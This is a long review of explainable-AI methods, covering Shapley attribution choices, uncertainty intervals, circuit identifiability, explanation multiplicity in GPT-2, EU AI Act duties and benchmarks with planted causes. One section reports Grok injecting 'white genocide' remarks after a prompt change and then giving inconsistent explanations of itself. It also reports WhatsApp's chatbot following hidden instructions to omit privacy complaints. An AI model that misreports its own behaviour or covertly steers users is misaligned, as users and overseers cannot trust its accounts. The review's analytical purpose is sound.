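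The choice matters even for a model as simple as $f = x_1$, which does not use $x_2$. Suppose both features follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and their correlation is 0.8. The input to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

| Features present | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
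| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when $x_2$ alone is present. Under conditional replacement, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the best guess for $x_1$ to 0.8. If $x_2$ comes first, it gets 0.8 and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.2. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$, whereas marginal replacement gives them 1 and 0.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement. They argue that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input, rather than observing the feature and inferring the others. Changing $x_2$ cannot change this model's output, so $x_2$ should get no attribution. They add that the original justification for SHAP called for conditional averages, which the software approximated with marginal ones. They think the approximation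 was right and later attempts to improve it were a mistake.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends conditional replacement for finding out which features carry information about the prediction in the real population. An auditor might want to know this to check whether a permitted feature is standing in for a forbidden one.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies a drawback of each choice. Marginal replacement creates off-distribution inputs. In the example, it would pair $x_1 = 1$ with a value of $x_2$ below −1 about 16% of the time, but only about 0.1% of real records with $x_1 = 1$ have $x_2$ below −1. This is harmless when the model ignores $x_2$, but a model that used both features might give odd outputs for such pairs. Conditional replacement requires a second model of how the features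 are related, and errors in that model change the explanation. If the tester estimated the correlation as 0.6, the attributions would become 0.7 and 0.3, even though $f$ had not changed.

Janzing and colleagues' argument is convincing in this example if faithfulness means identifying what made the model produce its output. A lender that used conditional replacement could list a factor that its model never scored, which the rules on denial notices forbid. Marginal replacement may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws every absent feature separately, even though it produces the most unrealistic inputs.

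*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which uses knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the expected $x_1$ to 0.8, so the attributions are again 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. The method also shows that all of the 0.4 is indirect, because $x_2$ affects the output only through $x_1$. If instead $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or something else causes both, the attributions are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The correlation is 0.8 in every case, so data on these two features alone cannot show which attributions apply.

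Marginal and conditional replacement are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, so Sarpong and Commey include the replacement rule in their ten-item checklist for attribution studies. The checklist also covers the reference data, how the method sampled combinations of features, and the uncertainty from that sampling. For tabular data, they report a current recommendation to use marginal replacement by default and to discuss the conditional version when features are meaningfully correlated. Giving both sets of attributions for $f = x_1$ would show the reader that $x_2$ is informative about the output but does not affect it.

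### Causes outside the recorded input

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on the social network X. Users had raised other subjects, including sports and Pope Leo, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025). xAI later blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the instructions it receives along with a user's message. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

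An explainer given only a user's question about baseball could have produced a neat set of attributions to the words in that question, but none of those words would have explained the political remark.

The chatbot's own explanations were inconsistent. On the Wednesday, it replied that it appeared to have been instructed to address the topic, according to *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (NBC DFW, 2025). *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes a similar answer. By Thursday morning, the chatbot was answering that nobody had programmed it to promote harmful ideologies. It gave Mediaite another explanation, that an update to its training had given the topic too much weight.

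Only the answers that mentioned an instruction fit xAI's statement. That statement is the best available reference standard, but xAI has an interest in calling the change unauthorised. NBC DFW notes that the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the replies using several accounts. This independent evidence makes an individual user's wording or history an unlikely cause, but it does not show whether the prompt or the training was changed.

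An instruction to leave something out is harder to notice, because the reply may look normal. Ofonagoro (2026) reports such a case in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*. A user who doesn't know about the privacy complaints would have no reason to ask why the chatbot omitted them.

Attributions miss such causes because they divide up the difference between the actual output and a comparison output, and the effect of a hidden instruction present in both runs cancels out. Suppose a language model handles the loan applications, and someone adds an instruction to deny everyone this month. If a denial counts as 1, the outcomes for the applicant and for a blank record are both 1, so there is no difference to divide and all three factors get zero.

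Removing one factor at a time never changes the original loan decision either. But if the tester removed all three factors, the original model would approve the applicant, while the system with the hidden instruction would still refuse. If a system still refuses after the tester removes everything in the record, that suggests the cause is outside the record.

More selective instructions are harder to detect this way. If the instruction were to deny anyone with high balances, an applicant with high balances and no missed payments would be denied, and removing the balances would reverse the decision. "High card balances" would be a true reason, but the test would not show that balances were decisive only because of an instruction, which the lender might soon withdraw.

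Documents that a system retrieves while preparing an answer can have the same effect. If the lender's system looks up a policy memo for each application, the memo is part of the input even though it isn't in the applicant's record. A tester who has the memo can remove it and run the system again. A human override is different because it comes after the model has finished. If a loan officer rejects someone the model would have approved, an attribution can accurately explain the model's score without explaining the rejection.

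An explanation should therefore specify which part of the system it covers. For a chatbot, it should include the version of the hidden instructions, the documents retrieved for the reply being explained, and which of these the tester varied. If the operator cannot release the instructions, the explanation can at least include a statement that they exist and that nobody tested their effect.

### Attributions as intervals

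Even when the input is complete, it may be unclear how far to trust an explanation's attributions if the model learned from few examples. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov, 2021) proposes giving each feature a range of attributions instead of a single value, with a wider range when there is less training data. The method replaces the model's predicted probabilities with a set of probabilities that the data could support, and finds each feature's lowest and highest attributions across that set.

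Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, apply a similar idea to decision trees, which sort records into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's prediction for a group is the share of its training records with the outcome in question. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a small number of imaginary extra records whose outcomes are unknown.
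2. Add them to the tree's groups in the way that would lower a feature's attribution the most, and recalculate it.
3. Do the same in the way that would raise it the most.

If 20 of the 60 records in a group have diabetes, the prediction is 0.333. One extra record could change it to anything from 0.328 (20/61) to 0.344 (21/61). If 2 of 6 records have diabetes, the prediction is also 0.333, but the range with one extra record is 0.286 to 0.429. Attributions that depend on small groups therefore get wider ranges.

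In one example, a tree predicted that a patient did not have diabetes. With two extra records, the three most important features had these attributions, ignoring the sign:

| Feature | Attribution | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose and body mass index rank clearly above age, but their ranges overlap each other, so the explanation should report them as the two main factors without ranking one above the other. When Zhu and colleagues averaged over possible placements of the extra records instead of taking the worst case, the two ranges no longer overlapped. A reader therefore needs to know whether the ranges come from the average or the worst case, and how many extra records were assumed.

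To check the method, the researchers retrained their models 100 times on resampled data. For random forests, which average many trees, features with wider ranges mostly had attributions that varied more after retraining, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57. These results show that the method can identify the less stable attributions, but they don't show that its ranges are wide enough. The method keeps each tree's splits fixed, whereas retraining can change them.

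The ranges show how the explanation might differ for a similar tree with slightly more data. They don't measure doubt about the tree that made the prediction, because its Shapley values are exact once the tree and the comparison data are fixed. The ranges therefore matter more to a doctor who wants to learn about diabetes than to someone auditing this particular prediction.

The comparison data can be uncertain too. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, consider a model with three yes-or-no features, $x$, $y$ and $z$, that accepts a case if at most one of them is present. For a case with none of them, the attribution to the absence of $z$ is

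$$\phi_z = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_xp_y)$$

where $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the shares of the population that have each feature, and the features are independent. Let $p_x$ and $p_y$ be one half. If $p_z$ is 0.75, $z$ gets 0.25 and the others get about 0.19 each, so $z$ comes first. If $p_z$ is 0.25, $z$ gets 0.08 and the others get about 0.15, so $z$ comes last. The model and the case are the same both times. An assessor who doesn't know how common $z$ is cannot tell which ranking is right.

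Cifuentes and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest attributions always occur when every uncertain share is at either the top or bottom of its range. That leaves $2^n$ combinations to check for $n$ features, and they show that finding the extremes is computationally hard in general, even for decision trees. With eight features of California housing data, they could check all 256 combinations. They estimated each share and its uncertainty from five samples of the data. Even when each sample held 12.8% of the records, the full ranking of features was uncertain for ten of the 20 predictions they examined.

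Two features' ranges can overlap even when the features cannot swap places in the ranking. For one house, the range for the age of local housing overlapped with those of three other features, yet age ranked above all three in every combination. The overlapping ends of the ranges came from different assumptions about the population, which could not both be true. To check whether a ranking is secure, an assessor should calculate the range of the difference between two attributions instead of comparing their separate ranges.

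### Access to outputs only

An outside auditor can often submit inputs and see the results without access to the model itself. This is enough to disprove many explanations. If a lender claims that a missed payment decided the outcome, the auditor can submit the same application without the missed payment and see whether the outcome changes. This test works only if the system treats test applications like real ones.

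How much the auditor can confirm depends on what the system returns. If it returns only "approved" or "denied", the auditor could test all eight possible applicants and still not know whether high card balances raised the applicant's score. High balances never change the loan model's decision, so a model that ignored them would make the same eight decisions. With access to the scores, the auditor could tell the two models apart, because an applicant with only high balances would score 0.4 under the loan model and zero under the model that ignored balances.

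Many attribution methods always give the same attributions to two models that have the same output for every input, a property Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance. Any method that relies only on outputs must have this property, so it cannot distinguish the two networks described earlier that check the bureaus' reports in opposite orders.

Most models also have too many possible inputs to test them all. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations. If a hidden rule affects one application in 10,000, an auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has about a 90% chance of missing it. If all 1,000 results fit the explanation, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of applications of the kind sampled. The auditor should report that figure, the number of queries, how they were chosen, and whether the system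 returned scores or only decisions.

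## When several explanations fit the same decision

An auditor with full access to a network can answer questions that can't be answered from its outputs alone. Two networks discussed earlier give every loan applicant the same score, but one checks the first bureau's report before the second and the other checks them in the opposite order. An auditor who could switch off parts of each network could find out which order it uses. But even full access may not narrow the explanations to one, because several accounts of a network's inner workings can pass the same tests.

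An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why this can fail. Underspecification means that the evidence is too thin to separate the candidate explanations, as when an auditor sees only the loan scores. It mainly affects methods that look for patterns, such as attributions, and the paper suggests allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination means that more than one cause was sufficient, as when an applicant missed two payments and either was enough for a denial. It mainly affects methods that switch off or replace parts of the network, and the paper suggests asking more searching questions about the network.

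*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions $q$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer for the network, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted candidates has the lowest error. This depends on the questions and the permitted candidates as well as on the network. If two candidates answer every question equally well, repeating the same questions on more data will not help.

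### A network with two sufficient pathways

The paper's example of overdetermination has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B. (They are no longer the credit bureaus' reports.) Each node copies the input, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The output therefore always equals the input. Changing the input cannot separate the two nodes, because both change with it.

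The usual test of a circuit sets every node outside it to 0 and compares the output with the full network's.

| Circuit kept | Output if X = 0 | Output if X = 1 | Matches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Three circuits pass. If we prefer the smallest, A and B tie, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Preferring the smallest also rules out the third circuit, which is the only one that describes the whole network.

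Interventions on single nodes do better. The tester forces one node to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run normally. A circuit that leaves out a node implies that forcing that node has no effect. For an input of 0, the results are:

| | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction from circuit A | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction from circuit B | 0 | 1 |
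| Prediction from circuit A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right each time. Forcing nodes to 0 leads to the same conclusion. For example, if the input is 1, circuit A implies that forcing A to 0 would lower the output to 0, but B keeps it at 1.

These interventions identify the circuit, but they don't single out one node as the cause of a particular output. When the input is 1, each node is enough on its own to produce the output, and a correct explanation has to include that fact.

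Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer all of them exactly. Here it was obvious which questions to add, but in a large network a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, so a tester may not know which inputs to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the "hydra effect", in which disabling seemingly important parts of a language model does not change its behaviour because other parts compensate.

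### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A full explanation had to state which logical steps the network used and which neurons carried them out.

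The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they did the following:

1. Run every possible part of the network by itself, with the rest deleted.
2. Keep the parts that still compute XOR perfectly.
3. For each neuron in those parts, find every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activity.

They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

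The researchers started with two algorithms, each a formula for XOR, and looked for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one input, copying the activity of the chosen neurons into a run on another input, and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 ways of matching a formula to neurons that passed every check, including matches for both formulas.

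Some of these explanations may differ very little. In another network of the same size, two successful formulas amounted to "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". The same neurons fitted both formulas, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. However, the first formula also fitted in two different places, because two neurons could each represent "at least one input is 1". This is a real difference in location, similar to the one in the two-pathway network.

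When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and preferring sparser circuits did not narrow the choice to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

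The numbers are probably this large partly because XOR has only four possible inputs. An interchange intervention combines two runs, so there are only 16 combinations to check for each step, and many explanations can fit so few observations. A richer task might rule out more. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests that the problem extends beyond logic gates, although those layers had at most three neurons each. The experiments show that the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how many explanations would fit a decision by a large language model.

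### Checks against random networks

Some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The equivalent for AI is to apply an explanation method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

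*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formal test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits.
2. Give the network random weights, apply the same method and record the fit again.
3. Repeat the second step for $B$ random networks.
4. Calculate $p = \dfrac{1 + \text{number of random networks that fit at least as well}}{B + 1}$.

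A low $p$ means that random networks rarely produce such a good fit. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, Google's language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. Much of that information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

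A probe that fails the test is therefore poor evidence that training put the information in a layer, though the layer may still contain it. The result also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In an experiment on place names, the researchers kept a model's trained representations of words and randomised only the layers that process them. The trained model's final layers predicted latitude and longitude significantly better than the random ones, so training had made those layers do more than pass on information already in the word representations.

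Passing the test shows that a result depends on something the network learned, but not that the network uses the information or that no other explanation would pass. In the two-pathway network, circuits A and B fit equally well, so they would pass or fail together.

There can be something to explain even in a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Such a network does compute the gate somehow, so one of those explanations could be right.

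### One model and thousands of analyses

Even if a method beats the random networks, two analysts may use it differently and get different explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this happened with GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the right name, Anna. Earlier research on circuits often used this model and task.

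Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to disable the connections outside it, how to measure its faithfulness and how to set its size. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the chosen threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and where in the network the behaviour mainly occurs.

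| Main location | Size of circuit | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Large | 41.1% |
| Late layers | Small | 28.5% |
| Late layers | Medium | 8.7% |
| Late layers | Large | 6.5% |
| Early layers | Small | 6.3% |
| Four other combinations | | 9.0% |

Two specifications picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. If all nine statements were equally common, this figure would be about 89%, the highest possible. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either.

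The two most common statements, which Mahale regards as contradictory, may conflict less than they seem to, because the early-layer circuits are mostly large and the late-layer ones mostly small. A small circuit might capture only the last steps of a process, while a large one might also capture the earlier steps. Comparing circuits of the same size helps to check this.

| Pairs compared | Different statements |
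|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same measure of faithfulness | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Size accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement, and the discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones. But the figures for circuits of equal size overstate the method's consistency. About 40% of the equal-size pairs involve circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which cover so much of the network that even random circuits of that size all produce the same statement. Without the pairs of large circuits, Mahale's results imply a disagreement rate of about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones.

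These percentages are not the chance that two real analysts would disagree, because analysts don't choose settings at random and some settings were much more likely than others to produce a circuit. For example, only a quarter of the specifications used comprehensiveness, but it accounts for 52% of the statements. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so by publication.

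### What the EU AI Act requires

Mahale designed the statements with the EU's AI Act in mind, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Providers must also assess which technical measures would help organisations using the system interpret its outputs.

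People affected by a decision have a separate right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording is looser than the US requirement to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons.

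The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either of these texts. It lets smaller companies submit the documentation on a simplified form and postpones many duties for high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the documentation duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement does not cover Article 86, so on a plain reading that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so it is unclear how much force the right has before then.

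Neither text mentions circuits, and a provider could probably describe a system's general logic without them. Mahale's results therefore matter mainly for providers that choose to submit circuits as evidence. Mahale proposes that these providers file a statement only if it is the most common one across all defensible specifications and accounts for a large enough share of them. The lowest threshold Mahale considers is 80%, but the most common statement about GPT-2 small accounted for 41.1% of specifications.

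The criterion would expose a provider that had picked a convenient setting, but it measures agreement rather than truth. The circuits with 5,000 or more connections would pass with a share of 100%, and so would random circuits of that size.

### Equally accurate models

A single network can have competing explanations, and different models can also make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. Researchers call a group of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

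If two lenders use different models from such a set, their explanations can differ and both be faithful, because each lender has to explain the model it used. Differences between the models matter more to someone who wants to learn about the data, since the data may support explanations other than the one drawn from a single accurate model. They also matter to a lender choosing between models, who might prefer one that doesn't rely on an applicant's sex.

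Differences between explanations do not always reflect differences between models, though. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality. They kept the models whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, 16 for houses and 27 for wine. When SHAP gave two models different top features for the same input, they checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was.

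| | Houses | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which SHAP gave different top features | 10% | 12% |
| Share of those that failed the sensitivity check | 76% | 66% |

Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of the differences come from the explanation method rather than the models. This is plausible, but the check does not prove it. The check shifts a feature by a fixed amount from its current value, whereas SHAP compares the current value with a typical one, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. With LIME, the models almost always had the same top feature. This could be because one feature really dominates or because LIME fails to show differences between models, and the results do not show which. The models' top features rarely differed with SHAP either, so datasets with more conflict between models might give different results.

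Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that some tests of explanations hide differences in how models with similar predictions use features. Suppose one model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another with similar predictions gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Six common measures compare only the order or the signs of an explanation's numbers with those of the weights, so they give any explanation the same score for both models, even though the first model relies relatively more on the first feature.

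The problem is worse when the reference is the same for every model, such as an outline of the horse in a photograph. A model that recognises the horse and one that recognises a source tag would have the same "correct" explanation. Rawal and colleagues therefore want explanations to change when a model's internal mechanism does. Their own test, AXE, only partly meets this requirement. It uses only the model's outputs on real records, so it could not distinguish the two networks that check the credit bureaus in opposite orders.

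### How much the disagreement matters

Mahale cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. The competing GPT-2 circuits do not seem to do this. If they did, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, but chance would produce almost all of that agreement given how often each circuit was right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

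This is good evidence against the reply, but stronger for some circuits than others. At the least accurate sizes, circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so they hardly reproduced the behaviour they were supposed to explain. At the most accurate sizes, circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed with each other on about 92% of sentences. Their outputs were similar for most purposes, although they failed on different sentences.

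Circuits with identical outputs may not be interchangeable. In the two-pathway network, A and B each reproduce every output. An engineer who believed A was the whole mechanism and disabled it to stop the behaviour would find that the behaviour continued, because B also produces it.

A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take this seriously, pointing out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But usefulness can settle the matter only once someone has said what the explanation is for. In the two-pathway network, A alone is a good explanation for predicting the output on ordinary inputs, but not for controlling the network.

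In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 of the EU AI Act must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that changes with an analyst's settings would be a weak basis for a challenge, because the other side could run the same tool with other settings and produce a different explanation.

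Richer interventions identified the right explanation in the two-pathway network, but they may not always do so. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions on the XOR network, and 159 matches still passed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that an algorithm can pass even when the network doesn't carry it out, if researchers allow sufficiently flexible matches between the two.

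The number of possible interventions is another obstacle. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's analysis, so testing every pair would take about 528 million interventions for each sentence, and a backup pathway might show up only when three or more connections fail together. Researchers would have to choose which interventions to try, and an untested one could still rule out an explanation that had passed so far.

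*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that survives the tests instead of an arbitrary one. For the two-pathway network under the usual test, a researcher would report that either pathway is enough and that the evidence does not show whether the network uses one or both. When too many explanations survive to list, as with the XOR network, the researcher could report what they have in common. If some place a behaviour in the early layers and others in the late layers, the researcher should leave its location out of the explanation or mark it as unknown.

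## Building test cases whose true cause is known

Thousands of explanations passed the tests on the XOR network, and nothing showed which of them was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known cause into the test case and checking whether an explanation method finds it. They can plant a rule in the data, write the model's formula, construct a network that runs a chosen algorithm, or train a language model to decide on a known basis. The language models are the closest to systems people use, but researchers have the least control over what these models do.

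### Data with a planted rule

The simplest approach is to generate data from a rule, train a model on it, and check whether explanations name the features in the rule. But the model may learn a different way to predict the labels. Suppose someone generated loan applicants with the formula used earlier, and everyone with a missed payment at the second bureau also had one at the first. A network could then be right every time without using the second bureau's records. An explanation that credited only the first bureau would be faithful to that network but fail the test.

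In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data by using only the objects at the edge. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) is named after the resulting difficulty, which is that an explanation may score badly because the model never learned the rule.

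*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) ruled out such shortcuts by giving photographs of similar bird species random labels, then altering only the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. The birds no longer helped to predict the label, so a network could do well only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 were right more than 95% of the time on new images. Nearly all of the attribution for these networks should have fallen within the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but on average it put only 69% of the attribution in that region, which covered 40% of the image.

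A benchmark can also make the problem worse. Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, generated 4,082 datasets from combinations of 12 rules and kept 11 that ranged from easy to hard for a standard model. The overall score gives more weight to the harder datasets, on which the model was least accurate and so least likely to have learned the rule.

Another remedy is to take the reference standard from the trained model instead of the rule. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a network to predict whether

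$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

exceeds 0.6, where each feature runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They lowered one feature at a time by one step and used the change in the network's output as that feature's true importance. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, gradients scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

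This result is less impressive than it looks, because the reference is almost a gradient itself and gradients were bound to do well. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0.5. The sine curve is flat at its top, so lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering $x_2$ by one step reduces it by 0.0028. With a network that tracked the sum, $x_2$ would get about 45 times as much credit as $x_1$. But without $x_1$, the sum could never exceed 0.375, well below the threshold. Integrated gradients, which here compares the record with one of all zeros, would put $x_1$ first. As with the loan, knowing the rule did not settle which question an explanation should answer.

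### Models with a known formula

Researchers who write the model themselves don't have to wonder whether it learned the rule. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each performing one simple kind of calculation. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the average squared error of three attribution methods, first on the hand-built network and then on the trained one.

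| Calculation | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.006 |
| OR | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.124 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.175 / 0.108 |

Errors were usually higher for the trained networks, but the methods may not have explained them worse, because the reference comes from the planted formula, which a trained network follows only approximately. Even for the hand-built networks, Lee and colleagues had to choose a baseline, usually zero, to turn each formula into reference values.

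Hand-built networks are particularly useful for finding software bugs. In one such network, some features have no effect on the predicted class. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a baseline input, should assign those features zero attribution, but a popular library's version assigned them large attributions, with an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a step that the library applied in the wrong place. When they followed the method's original description, the error fell to zero.

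Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate terms, each depending on one or a few features. If a term involved several features, they compared it with the sum of those features' attributions. For the loan, this would mean comparing the 0.6 from the two bureaus with the total for A and B. Attributions of 0.3 and 0.3 would pass, and so would 0.6 and 0. This sensibly avoids penalising a method for how it divides a joint effect, but the test therefore cannot show which division is better.

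On an additive model of the COMPAS reoffending data, SHAP had an error of 0.000 and LIME 0.781, where 0 means the attributions are in the right proportions. SHAP did well largely because of how it is defined. When a model just adds one term per feature, the feature's Shapley value is that term minus its average, and the researchers added the average back before comparing. On 2,000 artificial formulas, all the methods became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

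### Networks built to run a given algorithm

To test methods that look for circuits, researchers need a network whose internal workings they know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The resulting networks are unusual, because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more ordinary-looking networks to copy the algorithm. Their procedure was:

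1. Match each part of the known circuit to a part of the new network.
2. Apply the same interchange intervention (swapping in activity from another input) to a matched part in both networks. Train the new network to give the same output as the original.
3. Do the same to the unmatched parts of the new network, and penalise any change in its output.

They added the third step. Without it, unmatched parts of the network still influenced the output, so the intended circuit was not the whole mechanism.

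InterpBench presents 86 neural networks trained to contain known circuits, and uses 16 of them to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two, but they relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may have been wrong.

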